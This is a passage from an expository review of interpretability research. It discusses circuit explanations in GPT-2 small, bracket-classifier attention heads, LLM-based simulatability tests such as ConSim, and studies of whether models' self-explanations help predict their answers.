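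Nainani and colleagues found that the circuit does so well because of how researchers test it. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive their input only from the second "John". Ablating everything else therefore removes the input from the repeated "Mary", so the circuit always suppresses "John". In the intact model, one of the S-inhibition heads splits its attention between the two repeated names.

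When the researchers searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all the same heads, with some extra connections from the added words. The original list of heads was therefore still correct, but it was not enough to predict how strongly the model would prefer the right name.

Some of the model's failures are unrelated to anything in the circuit's description. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts that each named one of eight objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The failure rate for "the keys" was at least 75% in each of five random samples of prompts. These rates can't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues, who considered only the two names, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any answer other than the right name as a failure, including a word such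 as "the". The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but to predict the model's next word, a person must also know whether it will produce a name at all.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for features that are more active when the model fails. The strongest, labelled "cryptographic keys", predicted failure with a score of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the feature did not help, and accuracy on the prompts about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. This result does not support the explanation the label suggests, that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure better, at 0.93, but offered no explanation.

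### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues found a more striking case of a good predictor that is not a cause. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string with as many opening as closing brackets was also properly nested, so a rule that checks only the numbers and a rule that also checks the nesting gave the same answers. The rules give different answers for a string such as "())(", which has equal numbers but whose second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket left to match. Every model classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly, but the models disagreed about strings like this one.

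Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model had learned by looking only at its attention on ordinary strings. Some models had a head that distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

They then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one kind of head became worse at the nesting rule, as we would expect if the head helps to apply it. Models with the other, more common kind became better at it, so those heads had been making the models worse at the rule, even though they were just as good a sign that a model followed it.

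Whether the explanation is unfaithful depends on what it claims. The statement "this model follows the nesting rule" is true, but "this head carries out the nesting rule" is false for the more common kind of head. Both statements lead to the same correct predictions about new strings, so we can't use those predictions to tell which statement is true.

Li and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because they want to predict behaviour, and a pattern in the model can be a reliable sign of behaviour without causing it. Their method requires many models whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known, which is realistic for tiny transformers but not for large commercial models. Their results also cast doubt on the other kind of prediction. The ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and new strings were only weakly correlated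 (0.24). An intervention that has little effect on familiar inputs may therefore have a large effect on unfamiliar ones.

### Language models as simulators

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the simulator in place of a person. They tested explanations made of concepts, which are directions in a classifier's activations, much like features. Some concepts came from a sparse autoencoder and others from older mathematical methods. For each concept, the simulator received a few words that strongly activate it and its importance for each class.

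The simulator first read a description of the task and, in most versions, the concepts. It then usually studied 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and finally predicted the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the new texts came without explanations, and the classifier was wrong about half of the texts.

*ConSim* covered four classification tasks, including film reviews and short biographies that the classifier sorted by occupation. Running 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about $7. One method for finding concepts, non-negative matrix factorization, ranked first overall, and two others did worse than no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings. But when the simulator saw the real names of the classes, explanations made no detectable difference. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was solving the classification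 task itself and ignoring the concepts. So they also tested it with the names hidden, so that "surgeon" might become "Class_0", and explanations clearly helped. They acknowledged that there was no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

In September 2026, a replication showed that simulators can do well on both versions of the test without seeing any explanations or any of the classifier's predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used newer simulators and more datasets, and added highlighted words and written reasons to the explanations. They broadly reproduced the original ranking of the methods, but simulators that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

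A score of 0.7 is high because half of the test texts are ones that the classifier got wrong:

score = ½ × (share of the classifier's right answers that the simulator matches) + ½ × (share of the classifier's errors that it matches)

A simulator that scores 0.7 must match the classifier on at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 of the texts the classifier got wrong, because its share of matches on the texts the classifier got right can't be more than 1. For example, if the classifier got ten of 20 texts right, a score of 0.7 means 14 matches. At most ten of these can be on texts the classifier got right, so at least four must be on its errors. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.5.

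A simulator can match a classifier's errors without having seen them if both models tend to misclassify the same texts. For example, both might label the biography of a physician who often operates as a surgeon's. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the human labels. In either case, the simulator predicts the classifier's output without any information about how the classifier works.

Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four simulators, but not those of Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of the explanations made little difference. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, a poor method described the dentist class by contrasting it with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while a better one used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods averaged 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered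 the scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator's own knowledge was less useful. Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mostly rely on prior knowledge of the task, although this does not prove that they don't use the explanations.

Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" in which the only concept for each class is its name. It links Class_0 to "surgeon" but gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons. Yet it beat every real method, because a simulator given the meaning of Class_0 can again solve the task itself. Removing the names from explanations would not prevent this, since words such as "scalpel" and "operation" would reveal the same class.

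Poché and colleagues recommend including an uninformative explanation like this one in any test with hidden names. They also recommend including more of the classifier's errors, choosing new or difficult tasks, repeating the test often enough for stable results, and reporting the size and statistical significance of any gain. They advise using several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting each one's results separately. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

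Including more of the classifier's errors can create a problem when there are only two classes. If the classifier is wrong on 80% of the texts, a simulator that always gives the correct label scores 0.2, but one that always gives the opposite label scores 0.8. A simulator could learn to do this from the examples without understanding the classifier. Researchers should also report the score a simulator gets by reversing its own answers.

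### Do a model's own reasons help to predict it?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether language models' written explanations of their own answers help to predict their answers to similar questions. The 18 models tested included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The test used 7,000 such pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets.

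Their score divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the increase in accuracy divided by the largest possible increase, so a rise from 70% to 79% is a gain of 9/30, or 30%. The explanations improved predictions of every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy itself rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

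These gains alone do not show that the explanations are true of the models, because any sensible discussion of the patient might help. So Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model from another family that gave the same answer. The last column of the table shows the gain from these replacement explanations divided by the gain from the model's own.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Ratio |
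|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations did better than those borrowed from other models in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. But about nine tenths of the gain from having an explanation did not depend on which model wrote it. The borrowed explanations may still be true, since two models that give the same answer may have similar reasons for it. But the models that wrote them had no access to the inside of the model being explained.

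A good average can also hide serious failures. For 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single run is not enough to judge an explanation. This variation accounts for only part of the missing accuracy. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always picked the model's most likely answer would achieve a gain of 78%, but the real predictors achieved 36%.

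In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared such self-explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influence the answer. They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same passage. GPT-5 mini used a model's answer to one question to predict that model's answer to the other. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

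| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Reason given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Rewriting the evidence in fluent prose did not make it more useful than quoting the sentence. The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its value came from information about the passage. In one case, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini at first predicted that the model would give a date. In its reasoning, the model noted that the passage mentions no Eastern office, which a careful reader of the passage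 could also have noticed. After reading this, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

Hong and Roth also used one model's reasoning to predict the other two. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the others, about three quarters as much. The table therefore does not rank the models by faithfulness. They found the influential sentences by changing the input and measuring the effect on the answer, but did not check whether the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

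### What a correct prediction is evidence for

An explanation that improves a predictor's accuracy on some kind of input is useful to that predictor for that kind of input, even if the explanation is false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats usefulness as a third criterion beside faithfulness and plausibility, and defines it by whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as making better decisions. Improving an LLM simulator's predictions is only indirect evidence that an explanation helps people, because the simulator may already be better at the task than most people and may benefit from different information.

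A correct prediction is strong evidence that an explanation is faithful only if an unfaithful explanation would probably have led to a wrong prediction. Suppose a simulator is right 80% of the time with a faithful explanation and 75% of the time with one that is plausible but unfaithful. One correct prediction then raises the odds that the explanation is faithful by a factor of 80/75, or about 1.07. If the simulator were right only 20% of the time with the unfaithful explanation, the factor would be 4. Most of the results above are closer to the 1.07 case, because explanations by other models, or a bare list of class names, did about as well or better.

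Wrong predictions can be stronger evidence than correct ones, because they can refute an explanation. For example, GPT-2 small's answers when both names are repeated are evidence against the simple account of the circuit. But when an LLM is the simulator, a wrong prediction might only mean that it didn't use the explanation or used it incorrectly.

Correct predictions about new inputs, even surprising ones, mainly support a mechanistic explanation's account of what the model computes. Testing its claim about which parts do the computing also requires interventions, as the heads that worked against the nesting rule show. A better test of simulatability would give some people the best available description of a circuit and others a version that swaps the roles of two groups of heads. Everyone would then predict the model's behavior for inputs and interventions where the two versions imply different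 results. If the people with the original description did no better than the others, their success on ordinary prompts would not be evidence that the roles are right.
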